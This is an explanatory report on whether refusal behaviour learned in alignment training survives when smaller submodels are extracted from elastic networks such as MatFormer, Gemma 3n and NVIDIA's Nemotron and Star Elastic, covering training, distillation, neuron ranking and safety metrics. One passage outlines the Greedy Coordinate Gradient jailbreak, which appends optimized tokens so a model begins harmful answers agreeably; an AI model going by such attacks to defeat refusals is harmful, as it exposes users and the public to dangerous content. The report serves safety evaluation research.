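# Do safety properties survive when smaller models are extracted from elastic neural networks?

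## What is a nested submodel, and what would it mean for safety to survive extraction?

An elastic neural network is trained so that smaller models inside it also work. The largest model is called the full model. A nested submodel is a smaller model whose weights are a subset of the full model's, and extraction means saving a submodel as a separate model without further training. This approach is used mainly to save money, since one training run produces models in a range of sizes.

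Suppose a phone maker downloads such a network. Its developer has tested the full model and found that it refuses requests for bomb recipes but still answers questions about chemistry homework. The full model is too big for the phone, so the phone maker extracts a submodel half its size and ships that instead, but nobody has checked whether the submodel refuses the same requests.

The technology in this story already exists. In June 2025, Google released Gemma 3n, an elastic language model, in a larger version called E4B and a smaller one called E2B. According to Google's *Gemma 3n model overview*, E4B contains E2B's parameters, and developers can assemble models of sizes in between. Sanseviero and Ballantyne (2025), in *Introducing Gemma 3n*, described a tool for retrieving good in-between models, which Google had found by comparing scores on benchmarks like MMLU, a multiple-choice exam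 of general knowledge that doesn't test refusal. Two months later, Android Authority's *Google announces Tensor G5* (2025) reported that Google's Pixel 10 phones hold a small, fast model nested within a larger one, and that apps choose between the two.

### Inside a transformer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block moves information between tokens. It contains several heads, each of which weights the earlier tokens by relevance and copies information mainly from the most relevant ones. The feed-forward block then processes each token separately, through a wide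 hidden layer.

Neither part overwrites the token's vector. Each one reads the vector, computes an update and adds it on. The running total is the residual stream, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes it as the only channel through which the parts of the network communicate across layers and positions. What comes out at the top is therefore a sum:

final vector = starting vector + all attention updates + all feed-forward updates

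The model converts this final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

The feed-forward update is itself a sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it in this form:

FFN(x) = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + n_D w_D

Here x is the current vector, D is the number of neurons in the hidden layer, n₁ is how strongly the first neuron responds to x, and w₁ is the fixed vector that this neuron adds in proportion to its response. So each neuron detects a pattern in the residual stream and adds a vector back to it.

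Making a model smaller means leaving terms out of these sums. A narrower model drops neurons from the feed-forward sum, while a shallower one drops whole layers from the residual stream. The remaining terms change too, because every later layer reads a stream that lacks the dropped updates. For example, a neuron in layer 20 may respond differently, or not at all, even if its weights are exactly the same.

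### What alignment training changes

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text from a very large corpus. Alignment training then teaches it which continuations people want. *RISA* (2026) outlines the usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates demonstrations of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank the model's answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model. When developers include refusals of harmful requests in this data, the model learns to refuse them.

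Models already refuse some harmful questions before alignment training, though, so that training strengthens a weak tendency they already have. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that had only been pretrained. Mistral-7B refused about 16% of the harmful questions, Qwen-2.5-7B 35% and Llama-3-8B 48%.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared aligned models with their unaligned counterparts token by token and found that they differed mostly in the first few tokens of the answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats this as normal for current models, but its training method, which makes the model assess the user's intent before deciding how to respond, spread the difference over the whole assessment. The shallow pattern is a reason to worry about extraction, because if a refusal depends on whether the answer opens with an apology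 or with "Sure", a small shift in probabilities there can change the entire response, even when the submodel and the full model agree nearly everywhere else. This concern is an inference from ordinary models, as neither paper's result comes from a nested submodel.

It also matters which weights hold the changes from safety training. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) took pairs of models with the same architecture, one safety-trained and one not, and copied selected weights from the first into the second. They used 30 harmful prompts from each of three benchmarks, all of which the safety-trained model refused and the other answered. In one pair, copying the feed-forward weights restored 19, 17 and 27 refusals out of 30, while copying the attention weights restored 5, 2 and 10. The model with the copied feed-forward weights also refused 11 of 30 harmless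 prompts. Feed-forward blocks hold most of a transformer's weights, so part of the gap may come from the number of weights copied. Still, these are the blocks that elastic networks most often make narrower.

### Ways to get a smaller model

Width slicing keeps only some of the neurons, heads or channels in each layer. In the design that *MatFormer* (2023) introduced and Gemma 3n uses, the submodel keeps the neurons in each feed-forward block up to a cutoff and drops the rest. If the cutoff is 1,000, the sum above stops at n₁₀₀₀w₁₀₀₀ instead of continuing to n_D w_D. The order of the neurons is meaningful only because, during training, the early neurons belong to every size of model and have to work without the later ones.

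Layer skipping omits chosen layers and passes the residual stream directly to the next remaining layer. Products combine the two methods. The Gemma 3n configuration file in mistral.rs, an open-source program for running language models, lists a full model with 3.98 billion parameters in 35 layers, an official E2B submodel with 1.91 billion in 30, and a series of sizes between them.

Early exit stops at an intermediate layer and produces the output from there, but an intermediate vector isn't normally in a form the output stage can use. *Telescopic Language Models* (2026) builds on a family of nested models trained to produce output at a few fixed depths. At any other depth, the truncated model had a perplexity between 100 and 100,000. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing among when it predicts the next one, so at the upper end the truncated model's predictions are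 almost useless.

Some early-exit systems solve the problem by adding parts. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (Najmuldeen and Mousavi, 2026) uses one such method, Balcony, which freezes a finished model and trains a small module at each exit, made of one extra transformer block and a normalization layer. The modules learn to match the full model's output probabilities, a process called distillation. Strictly, such an exit is not a nested submodel, because it contains weights that the full model lacks. It is a closely related design, and one of the few on which anyone has measured safety.

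Models can also skip layers token by token. A router, which is a small trained network, uses a token's vector at a given layer to determine whether to run that layer or bypass it. Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, studied several such systems and built their own on the 32-layer Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their router can run or skip each of the 32 layers, so a single token has about 4.3 billion possible paths, and the next token may take a different one. When a layer is skipped, a small adapter replaces most of its computation.

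This affects what testers can examine. An extracted submodel is a file with fixed weights, which a tester can run on any set of prompts. A router produces no such file, so the tester can only examine the model and router together, using prompts that they hope will exercise the same paths as real use. mistral.rs' *MatFormer and elastic model sizing* documents an intermediate arrangement, in which a single file holds several sizes and the user chooses one at loading time. For testing purposes, that is a collection of ordinary fixed models. In June 2025, Sanseviero and Ballantyne described letting a running Gemma 3n switch between E4B and E2B as a future capability.

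Elastic training also differs from compressing a finished model. Pruning removes weights after training, usually with some repair afterwards, and quantization keeps all the weights but stores each one with fewer bits. In both cases the compressed model never ran during the original training. A MatFormer submodel did. At every training step the procedure picks one of a few sizes at random, runs the network at that size and updates the weights it used. (The name "Matryoshka" also attaches to embeddings, which nest the coordinates of an output vector, and to sparse autoencoders, which nest the feature list of an interpretability tool; neither nests a whole model.)

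Submodels that took part in training should hold up better than pruned ones, so a loss of safety after pruning may overstate the danger for nested submodels. But this reassurance covers only what the submodels were trained to do, so it doesn't extend to refusing harmful requests if they were trained only to predict web text. The in-between sizes that *MatFormer* assembles by mixing widths across layers were never trained in those combinations, although they predict text well.

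### Measuring safety

The unsafe-response rate is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer. The false-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Zong and colleagues point out that an evaluation needs both, since a model that refuses every request has an unsafe-response rate of zero but is useless. Li and Harris report both rates, using one automatic judge, a classifier called WildGuard, to score every complete answer. Using a single judge matters when comparing two models, because two judges can disagree about the same answer.

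The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests a model answers after someone alters the prompt to defeat refusal. Najmuldeen and Mousavi used the Greedy Coordinate Gradient attack, which appends a string of tokens to the request and repeatedly swaps tokens to make the model more likely to begin its reply agreeably. They ran it for 150 steps on each of 50 harmful requests per benchmark and counted a success when the judge's score passed 0.5.

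The literature doesn't use these names consistently. Yu and colleagues use "attack success rate" for how often models comply with plain harmful requests, while the unsafe-response rates in *SafeDepth* include results on jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around refusal. Small test sets can also make two models look equal or different by chance, since a 10% rate measured on 50 requests has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

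### Three meanings of "survive"

The weakest claim is that the submodel has the same rates as the full model on a test set, such as the same rate of harmful answers. Benchmark results can support this claim, and it is enough for some purposes. For example, a company can use the rate to estimate how many harmful answers to expect per million harmful requests, provided the test requests resemble the real ones.

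A stricter claim is that the submodel makes the same decision on each prompt. Equal rates don't imply it. Take ten harmful requests:

| Request | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | safe | safe | **unsafe** | safe | safe | safe | safe | **unsafe** | safe | safe |
| Submodel | safe | **unsafe** | safe | safe | safe | **unsafe** | safe | safe | safe | safe |

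Both models have an unsafe-response rate of 20%, but they disagree on four requests out of ten, and all of the submodel's failures are new. Comparing the rates doesn't show this because the two new failures cancel out the two repaired ones. If both models fail on a share u of the requests, and u is no more than half, they can disagree on any share from 0 to 2u. For example, two models that each fail on 5% of 1,000 requests might fail on the same 50, or the submodel might have 50 failures that its developer has never seen.

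That matters to the phone maker. Suppose the full model's developer wrote a filter to catch its known failures. The filter would block requests 3 and 8, which the submodel handles safely, and let through requests 2 and 6, on which the submodel fails.

Chatbots usually pick each token partly at random, so the same model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. A fair comparison of individual decisions therefore needs either many samples per prompt or greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token. Attacks complicate the comparison because an attacker may tailor the altered prompt to the model under attack. Najmuldeen and Mousavi optimized their strings separately for each exit, so their attack success rates measure how easily each exit can be broken. They don't show whether two exits respond alike to the same text.

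The strongest claim is that the submodel refuses by the same internal mechanism as the full model. A nested submodel may not share that mechanism, even though all its weights come from the full model. Extraction may remove the weights that produced the refusals, or keep them but change the input they receive.

Matching behaviour doesn't settle the question either, because largely different sets of neurons can produce the same refusal behaviour. Yu and colleagues searched for refusal circuits, small sets of feed-forward neurons that produce refusals when all the other feed-forward neurons are switched off. In each of three pretrained models, they found a circuit with under 1% of those neurons that refused every harmful question in a test set. This result doesn't show whether the circuits can tell harmful questions from harmless ones. They then repeated the search from scratch at a single stage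 of Llama-3-8B's alignment training. The circuits they found reproduced the refusal behaviour but shared only 26% of their neurons on average.

These were full-size models with nothing cut out, so they provide only indirect evidence about extraction. Redundancy may help a behaviour survive, because a cut that destroys one circuit may leave another intact. But the submodel may then rely on a different circuit from the one studied in the full model, so findings about that circuit may not carry over. A developer also cannot assume that refusal works the same way in every elastic family. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods on three models and found that the method changed how the model computes a refusal.

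A mechanism can also survive in part. Li and Harris studied token-by-token skipping, which is related to extraction but not the same. They found that a model's intermediate layers could already register a request as harmful, while running or skipping a single later layer still changed whether the final answer was safe. Recognizing harm and refusing to help with it depend on different layers. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read a property from the model's internal activations, might therefore still detect harmful requests in a submodel that answers them.

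## How are nested submodels trained and extracted, and where does alignment training enter?

A submodel can refuse a request only with the weights it keeps, so it matters which sizes the developer ran while training the network to refuse. Google optimized Gemma 3n's two main sizes together. NVIDIA takes finished models that have already gone through alignment training and makes them elastic.

### MatFormer

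Gemma 3n's design comes from *MatFormer*, which nests only the feed-forward blocks because they account for around 60% of a transformer's size and computation. The attention blocks, embeddings and residual stream keep their full width in every submodel.

The nested models S, M, L and XL use an eighth, a quarter, half and all of the hidden neurons in each feed-forward block. The largest language model in the study has 850 million parameters and 6,144 hidden neurons per block. S uses the first 768 of them, M the first 1,536 and L the first 3,072. S still has 582 million parameters because the rest of the network doesn't shrink.

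Training uses ordinary next-token prediction. Each step runs one size, picked at random, so over many steps the procedure minimizes an average:

average loss = ¼ loss(S) + ¼ loss(M) + ¼ loss(L) + ¼ loss(XL)

The first 768 neurons are part of every size, so they receive a gradient, the signal for adjusting a weight, at every step. The last 3,072 receive one only when the procedure picks XL.

| Neurons in each block | Sizes that use them | Share of steps that update them |
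|---|---|---|
| 1 to 768 | S, M, L, XL | 100% |
| 769 to 1,536 | M, L, XL | 75% |
| 1,537 to 3,072 | L, XL | 50% |
| 3,073 to 6,144 | XL | 25% |

In the 850-million-parameter model, each size was trained on 80 billion tokens, so the first 768 neurons were trained on 320 billion tokens and the last 3,072 on only 80 billion.

Because the sizes share weights, training one more can also make another worse. Raising XL's share of the training steps from 25% to 41% lowered XL's loss on held-out text from 2.846 to 2.829 but raised S's loss from 2.970 to 3.010. Both changes are larger than the 0.01 gap that *MatFormer* counts as significant when comparing its method with an older one.

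All of this happens in pretraining. The paper's language models never went through alignment training, so they provide no evidence about refusals.

### Mixing widths across layers

MatFormer trains four sizes, but a user can extract many more by choosing a width separately for each layer, a method called Mix'n'Match. For example, the first ten layers might use the M width and the rest the L width. The paper's language models have 16 layers, so the four widths give 4¹⁶ combinations, or about 4.3 billion. Only the four combinations with the same width in every layer run during training.

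The researchers recommend combining blocks so that the width changes as little as possible from layer to layer and the wider blocks come later. A model that goes from M to L works better than one of similar size that goes from S to XL, probably because it is closer to the uniform models that were trained. In their tests, this rule did at least as well as an evolutionary search, an automated method that generates many combinations and keeps refining the best ones. Under a limit of 278 million feed-forward parameters, the rule reached a loss of 2.90 and the search reached 2.91.

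Both methods aim for a low loss on ordinary text, which is weak evidence about refusals. Checking refusals in every combination isn't feasible, because running a single prompt through each one would take almost nine years at a million combinations per second. A developer who wants some assurance has to offer a short list of combinations or test the one the user picks.

Once-for-All, an earlier method, includes mixtures in training by picking a random width for each layer at every step. In *MatFormer*'s comparison, this gave worse results at the smallest and largest sizes, because random mixtures are nearly always medium-sized.

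### Gemma 3n and Gemma 4

Gemma 3n has two main sizes, E2B and E4B, instead of four. Sanseviero and Ballantyne explained that Google optimized E2B inside E4B in the same training run. A developer can build a model of intermediate size by setting the hidden width of each feed-forward block, from 8,192 to 16,384 neurons, and skipping some layers. Layer skipping is an addition to the original MatFormer design, which changes only widths.

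The MMLU scores that Google published for its recommended in-between models come from pretrained checkpoints, saved before alignment training. The published evidence for these sizes therefore comes from models that had not yet been trained to refuse requests as the released assistant does.

Gemma 4 also has small models called E2B and E4B, but its E2B probably isn't nested in its E4B. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists a separate pretraining set-up for each, with 4,096 chips for E2B and 6,144 for E4B. Their residual streams also seem to differ in width, which MatFormer slicing would leave unchanged. Both models have a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, but E2B's main embedding table has 400 million parameters and E4B's has 670 million, or roughly 1,500 and 2,600 parameters per token.

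The report credits Gemma 3n for another memory-saving feature but never mentions MatFormer or nesting. It also doesn't explicitly state that Google trained the two models separately, so some doubt remains. Still, a finding about Gemma 3n's E2B may not apply to the Gemma 4 model of the same name.

### Nemotron Elastic

*Nemotron Elastic* (Taghibakhshi, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2025) turned a finished NVIDIA model with 12 billion parameters, Nemotron Nano V2, into an elastic network that contains submodels of 9 billion and 6 billion parameters. Nemotron Nano V2 is a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Most of its layers aren't standard transformer layers. Some are Mamba layers, which carry a fixed-size summary of the earlier text instead of looking back at every token.

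Unlike MatFormer training, ordinary training doesn't put a model's neurons in order of importance, so keeping the first half would be like keeping a random half. The team therefore ranked the finished model's parts by importance before slicing it.

To rank the neurons, they ran the model on 1,024 text samples of 8,192 tokens each and added up the size of each neuron's response:

score of neuron i = sum over all tokens of |response of neuron i|

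They scored attention heads, Mamba heads and residual stream channels in similar ways. They then ranked each kind from highest to lowest score, so that a smaller model always keeps the highest-scoring parts.

For layers, they measured how much the output changes when a layer is missing:

score of layer j = sum of (full output − output without layer j)² / sum of (full output)²

The output here is the raw scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities. The team found the layer whose absence mattered least, set it aside, and repeated the measurement on the rest, because a layer's importance depends on which others are present.

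These rankings show what to drop first, but not how much of each kind to drop. A 6-billion-parameter model could have a few wide layers or many narrow ones. The team trained a router, a small network, alongside the model to choose how many channels, heads, neurons and layers to keep for a given target size. Unlike the token-by-token routers in *SafeDepth*, it doesn't take the user's text as input, and its choices stay fixed after training. Each submodel is therefore an ordinary model that a tester can save and run.

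The training itself is distillation. A frozen copy of the original 12-billion-parameter model serves as the teacher. At each position in the training text, the teacher and the submodel both assign a probability to every possible next token v, and the loss measures how far apart they are:

loss = sum over v of p_teacher(v) × ln(p_teacher(v) / p_submodel(v))

The team trained on 110 billion tokens. For the first 65 billion, they used texts of up to 8,192 tokens and trained the three model sizes equally often. For the other 45 billion, they used texts of up to 49,152 tokens so that the submodels would recover the ability to reason at length, and gave the full model half of the training and the submodels 30% and 20%. Equal shares had hurt the full model, which scored 72.3% on the AIME 2025 mathematics exam, compared with 75.8% under the unequal split.

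Averaged over six reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, the three sizes scored 77.4, 76.0 and 70.6. The original model also scored 77.4, but distillation had changed the weights of the elastic model of the same size. The elastic model did better on AIME 2025 (75.8% against 72.5%) and worse on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU (76.2% against 78.5%). A safety test of the original model therefore doesn't automatically cover even the full-size elastic model, let alone its submodels.

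### Star Elastic

In *Star Elastic*, NVIDIA researchers Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Nemotron 3 Nano, a newer mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. Many of its layers contain 128 small feed-forward blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them, so about 3.6 billion parameters are active for any one token. The researchers used 160 billion tokens to train submodels of 23 billion and 12 billion parameters inside it.

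These submodels keep every layer, attention head and expert. They are only narrower:

| | 30B | 23B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons per expert | 1,856 | 1,600 | 960 |
| Channels in the residual stream | 2,688 | 2,304 | 1,920 |

A MatFormer slice keeps all of the full model's residual stream channels, but the 12-billion-parameter model here lacks 29% of them. Every part of the network that read from or wrote to the missing channels loses those inputs or outputs.

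The researchers chose to reduce width rather than depth after an early comparison on the pretrained base model. They removed 15% of the model, either by narrowing it or by dropping layers, then distilled each version on 25 billion tokens. The narrower version kept 98.1% of the original's average benchmark score, and the shallower one kept 95.2%. Both were trial models, not the final nested ones.

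Slicing harms some abilities more than others. On AIME 2025, the 12-billion-parameter submodel scored 78.5% and the full model 88.5%. On a set of simulated airline customer-service tasks, the scores were 24.7% and 43.3%. Because the losses are so uneven, a good average score is weak evidence about behaviours the benchmarks don't test, such as refusal.

Star Elastic also lets a user switch sizes mid-response, so that one submodel generates the reasoning and another generates the answer. Reasoning with 23 billion parameters and answering with 30 billion gave the best tradeoff between speed and accuracy over a wide range of time limits. Compared with NVIDIA's standard way of limiting reasoning time, switching improved accuracy by up to 16% and cut the delay by a factor of up to 1.9.

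Using one model for the reasoning and another for the answer complicates safety testing. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the 23B-to-30B pair produced an average of 11,020 tokens of reasoning and 1,066 tokens of answer, so the smaller model wrote 91% of the text. If a reasoning model works out whether to refuse during its reasoning, that decision depends largely on the smaller model. The larger model continues from the reasoning and might correct a bad plan or follow it. Testing each model alone wouldn't show which, so a tester needs to run the pair. Three sizes allow six such pairs, in addition to the three models used alone.

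NVIDIA also released the family in two lower-precision formats. One of them needed another round of distillation, on about 5 billion tokens, to recover the accuracy lost in quantization. Across all formats, the family includes nine models.

### What the distillation data contained

Distillation compares the teacher and the submodel only on the text in the training data. For distillation to train the submodel to refuse, this text must include harmful requests, but it doesn't need to include refusals. If the text contains a request for a bomb recipe, an aligned teacher gives most of its probability at the start of the answer to openings like "I'm sorry". The loss pushes the submodel towards the same openings, whatever answer the text actually contains. If the data has no such requests, the loss never directly measures whether the submodel refuses them. The submodel may refuse anyway, since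 its initial weights came from an aligned model.

Even if harmful requests are present, they may have little influence. Suppose that at the start of an answer, the teacher refuses with 95% probability and the submodel with 50%. If refusing and complying are the only two options, the loss at that position is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.5) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.5), or about 0.49. If one token in a million is at such a position, the failure adds about 0.0000005 to the average loss. That is about 20,000 times smaller than the 0.01 gap that *MatFormer* counts as significant, so a researcher watching the average loss would not notice it.

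For Nemotron Elastic, NVIDIA reused a data mixture it had prepared for an earlier compressed model. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), 70% of the mixture came from the original model's post-training data (the examples used to turn a pretrained model into an assistant) and 30% from pretraining data. The team chose this split because it gave the best accuracy in mathematics. The report cites a synthetic safety-alignment dataset from Gretel, so the post-training data probably included some safety examples, but the description of the mixture doesn't say how many refusals or harmful requests it contained.

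Star Elastic used the same 70:30 split, with data from its own parent model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists public collections of the data for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the reward model that NVIDIA used for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Taghibakhshi and colleagues tried adding answers that the parent model had generated for reinforcement learning. The average benchmark score was 73.4 without these answers, and 73.0, 73.2 and 72.6 when they made up 30%, 50% and 70% of the data, so the team left them out. The benchmarks covered mathematics, science, coding, general knowledge and instruction following. If the discarded answers included many refusals, leaving them out could have weakened refusal without lowering any of these scores.

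Neither elastic paper reports how many refusals its data contains or a refusal rate for any submodel. For Star Elastic, an outsider could start counting refusals because the parent's training data is public.

### Three orders of work

Alignment training can enter this process at three different points.

The simplest approach is to pretrain an elastic network, align only the full model and slice it afterwards. The alignment team can then treat the network like any other. But because every alignment step runs at full width, part of the refusal behaviour can end up in neurons that the smaller models lack, and the responses of those models are never checked during training.

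In the closest published experiment, *MatFormer* trained image classifiers using combinations of ordinary or nested pretraining and ordinary or nested fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. When both stages were nested, the full classifier, with 306 million parameters, was 85.6% accurate, and a slice with 156 million was 85.0% accurate. When only fine-tuning was nested, a slice of this size was 82.8% accurate. Nested pretraining followed by ordinary fine-tuning corresponds to aligning only the full model, but the paper reports only the full classifier's accuracy for this combination, not the accuracy of the slices.

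A developer can instead align all the chosen sizes by continuing to pick among them at random while training on refusals, so that each gets direct feedback on harmful requests. The sizes would probably compete for shared weights, as they do in pretraining, so the full model might lose a little quality. Mix'n'Match models would still get no direct training.

The remaining option is to align an ordinary model first and then make it elastic by distillation, as NVIDIA did. (Balcony, the early-exit method from the previous section, also distils from a finished model.) The aligned teacher can already refuse harmful requests, so its outputs can serve as training targets for submodels of every size. How much of this refusal behaviour the submodels learn depends on the distillation data and on which parts of the model the ranking kept.

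| Release | When alignment training happened |
|---|---|
| MatFormer language models | Never |
| Gemma 3n (E4B, E2B) | Google's developer guide doesn't specify which sizes took part |
| Gemma 4 (E4B, E2B) | Does not apply if, as seems likely, these are separate models |
| Nemotron Elastic (12B, 9B, 6B) | Before the model became elastic |
| Star Elastic (30B, 23B, 12B) | Before the model became elastic |

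Comparing the weights in the released Gemma 3n files would narrow down how Google aligned E2B. If the assistant version of E2B exactly matches the corresponding part of E4B, Google either aligned the full model and then sliced it or aligned both sizes together, since both methods leave the shared weights identical. If the weights differ, E2B had some training of its own.

NVIDIA's earlier work gives reason to doubt that distillation alone is enough. Before Nemotron Elastic, the company used pruning and distillation to make a 9-billion-parameter model from the same 12-billion-parameter original. It then gave the pruned model another round of direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning, which *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* describes as critical for using tools and following instructions. The paper also reports that another round of reinforcement learning from human feedback brought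 answers closer to human preferences. So distillation hadn't fully restored these behaviours, though refusal isn't one of them.

The published recipe for the elastic 9-billion-parameter model has no alignment stage after distillation. Adding one would be harder than for a pruned model, because training the 9-billion-parameter submodel on its own would change weights it shares with the other sizes. Saving the submodel as a separate file first would protect those weights, but the submodel would then no longer be nested.

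### A toy refusal margin

A simplified example, with a network of four neurons and one harmful request, shows how a slice can comply when the full network refuses. The refusal margin is the model's preference for refusing over complying. It starts at −1.0 because the model complies by default, and each neuron adds to it. The model refuses if the total is above zero.

Full model: −1.0 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.9 + 0.7 = +1.5, so it refuses

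Half-width slice: −1.0 + 0.5 + 0.4 = −0.1, so it complies

The slice fails because the two missing neurons contributed 1.6, more than the full model's margin of 1.5. This can happen with ordinary weights, because nothing in the full model's training pushed more of the refusal into the first two neurons.

If the margin is the natural logarithm of the odds of refusing, the full model refuses 82% of the time with sampling, and the slice 48% of the time. With greedy decoding, the full model consistently refuses while the slice consistently complies.

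Aligning only the full model can't reliably prevent this. Its training loss depends on the total, so these two sets of contributions look equally good:

| Neuron contributions | Full model | Half-width slice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.9, 0.7 | +1.5 | −0.1 |
| 1.2, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 | +1.5 | +1.1 |

Training might end up with either one. In the bottom row the slice refuses, but only by luck.

Aligning every size trains the half-width model to refuse directly, so its refusal no longer depends on luck. When the procedure picks the half-width model, it complies with the request and receives a high loss. Only the parts that ran receive a gradient, so the update raises the contributions of the first two neurons. If these rise to 0.8 and 0.7, the half-width model's margin becomes +0.5 and the full model's becomes +2.1, and both refuse. Distilling every size from an aligned teacher would have a similar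 effect if the data includes requests like this one.

In a real network, thousands of neurons in dozens of layers contribute to a refusal, and slicing would change the contributions of those that remain. Some neurons also make compliance more likely, so a slice that removes them can refuse more often than the full model. Training a model to refuse one set of harmful requests doesn't guarantee that it will refuse very different ones.

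### When the ranking drops a rare but important part

When a trained model is made elastic, a ranking determines which neurons come first. Nemotron Elastic ranks neurons by the total size of their responses, which for a fixed set of samples gives the same order as ranking by average size. This favours neurons that are always a little active over neurons that respond strongly to rare inputs.

Suppose neuron A responds at 0.5 on every token, while neuron B responds at 40 on one token in a thousand, always in harmful requests, and at 0 on the rest. A's average is 0.5 and B's is 0.04, so A ranks far higher, even if A does nothing useful and B makes the model refuse. The score also leaves out the vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream, so it can't distinguish a strong response with a small effect from one with a large effect.

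Ranking by the square root of the average squared response can help, because it gives more weight to large values. A would still score 0.5, but B would score about 1.3 and rank higher. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* used squares of this kind for part of its scoring.

But no formula can detect a neuron that never responds during the measurement. If one text in 10,000 contains a harmful request, a random set of 1,024 samples has a 90% chance of containing none. B's score would then be zero under either formula. The ranking of layers has the same weakness, because a layer that matters only for refusing harmful requests hardly changes the output on other text.

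When a submodel loses a function because the neurons behind it were ranked low, later distillation can rebuild that function in the neurons that remain. But Taghibakhshi and colleagues used the same data mixture to rank the parts of Nemotron Elastic and to distill it. If harmful requests are rare in that mixture, the neurons that respond to them are likely to be ranked low, and distillation has few examples from which to restore the refusals.

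## How closely does a submodel follow the full model, and does that make it equally safe?

MatFormer's models of different sizes share weights and are trained on the same text, and NVIDIA's submodels are also trained to match the outputs of a common teacher model. Both methods should make a submodel's predictions resemble the full model's. If the resemblance is close enough, a developer might rely on the full model's test results instead of testing the submodel.

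Researchers have measured how closely submodels follow the full model in a few model families, mainly to make text generation faster. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens, a large model checks them all at once, and the system keeps the tokens before the first one the large model rejects. The more often the two models agree, the more time this saves.

### The Matryoshka suite

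Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Matryoshka Language Model Suites*, trained models with 500 million, 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters together, on 35 billion tokens of educational web text. Each smaller model forms the bottom of the next one:

| Model | Layers | Width of its top layers |
|---|---|---|
| 500M | 24 | 1,024 |
| 1.5B | the same 24, plus 10 | 2,304 |
| 3B | the same 34, plus 5 | 4,352 |

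The network needs a junction wherever its width grows. After layer 24, each token's vector has 1,024 numbers, but layer 25 takes 2,304. The junction looks up 1,280 new numbers for the token in the embedding table, rescales the old vector to match their magnitude, and joins the two. Without rescaling, the old vector would usually be much larger than the new numbers, which makes training unstable. A second junction follows layer 34.

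Each size also has its own output stage, and the 3B model does not use the 500M model's, which has about 50 million parameters. The 500M model is therefore close to an early exit and not quite a nested submodel.

One pass through the network produces predictions from all three sizes, so distillation adds almost no computation. The loss for each smaller model is 70% ordinary next-token prediction and 30% distillation from the 3B model.

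For comparison, Godey and Artzi trained three separate models of the same sizes on the same number of tokens. The nested models came within half a percentage point of the separate models on average benchmark accuracy, using 36% less computation.

The nested models also resembled each other more. One measure was KL divergence, which is zero only when two sets of probabilities are identical. NVIDIA's distillation loss uses the same formula, with the full model as the teacher. Nested pairs had a lower KL divergence than separately trained pairs, and they more often gave the highest probability to the same next token. The effect was strongest for the 1.5B and 3B models, whose agreement was 5.7% higher at the end of training. When the 500M model drafted text for the 3B model, the accepted drafts were about 5% longer on average under one common sampling method.

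The 5.7% is a gain over separately trained models, not the share of tokens on which the nested models agree. Separately trained models already agree on many tokens because a lot of text is easy to predict. In speculative decoding, a disagreement only slows generation, since the large model replaces the rejected token, but an extracted submodel has no larger model to correct its mistakes.

None of these models had any safety training, so Godey and Artzi's results can't show whether two sizes would refuse the same requests. They list the interaction between nested training and alignment among their open questions.

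### Shared weights or distillation?

Both probably contribute to the agreement. Godey and Artzi trained a smaller family of models, with 50, 100 and 200 million parameters, at distillation weights of 0, 30, 50 and 70%. Each increase reduced the KL divergence between the largest model and each of the two smaller ones. But at 50% the largest model began to predict text less well than its separately trained counterpart, and at 70% every size got worse. A developer can therefore increase agreement somewhat by accepting lower quality.

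That experiment doesn't isolate the effect of shared weights, because the models shared weights in all four runs. *MatFormer* comes closer, because it trained its models without distillation. It measured consistency by giving two models the same opening text and counting how many of the generated tokens matched. In the 850-million-parameter family, the submodels were up to 11.5% more consistent with XL than separately trained models of the same sizes were with a separately trained XL. Their KL divergence from XL was also lower. The advantage in consistency shrank slowly as the families grew from 78 million to 850 million parameters.

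Part of the advantage, though, may come from the extra training that the shared weights receive. S reached a loss of 2.970, compared with 3.017 for its separately trained counterpart, and two models that both predict text well tend to agree even if they share no weights.

Sharing weights with the full model is not enough to make a submodel work. *Telescopic Language Models* rebuilt the Matryoshka design at 200 million parameters and found that predictions were nearly useless at untrained depths, even though every layer came from the full model. Much of the problem was in the output stage, which had never received vectors from those depths. Retraining only that stage helped, but the truncated model was still about six times worse than one trained at that depth. When the researchers trained a randomly chosen depth alongside the full model at every step, all 20 depths worked, and perplexity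 fell smoothly from 81 with one layer to 15 with all 20.

MatFormer's mixed-width models work without such training, probably because all sizes share an output stage. But these results are all for ordinary text, not refusals.

### Do the activations match?

Two models can produce similar text from quite different internal activations. Similar output is therefore not enough to show that safety survives in the strictest sense, which requires the submodel to refuse by the same mechanism as the full model.

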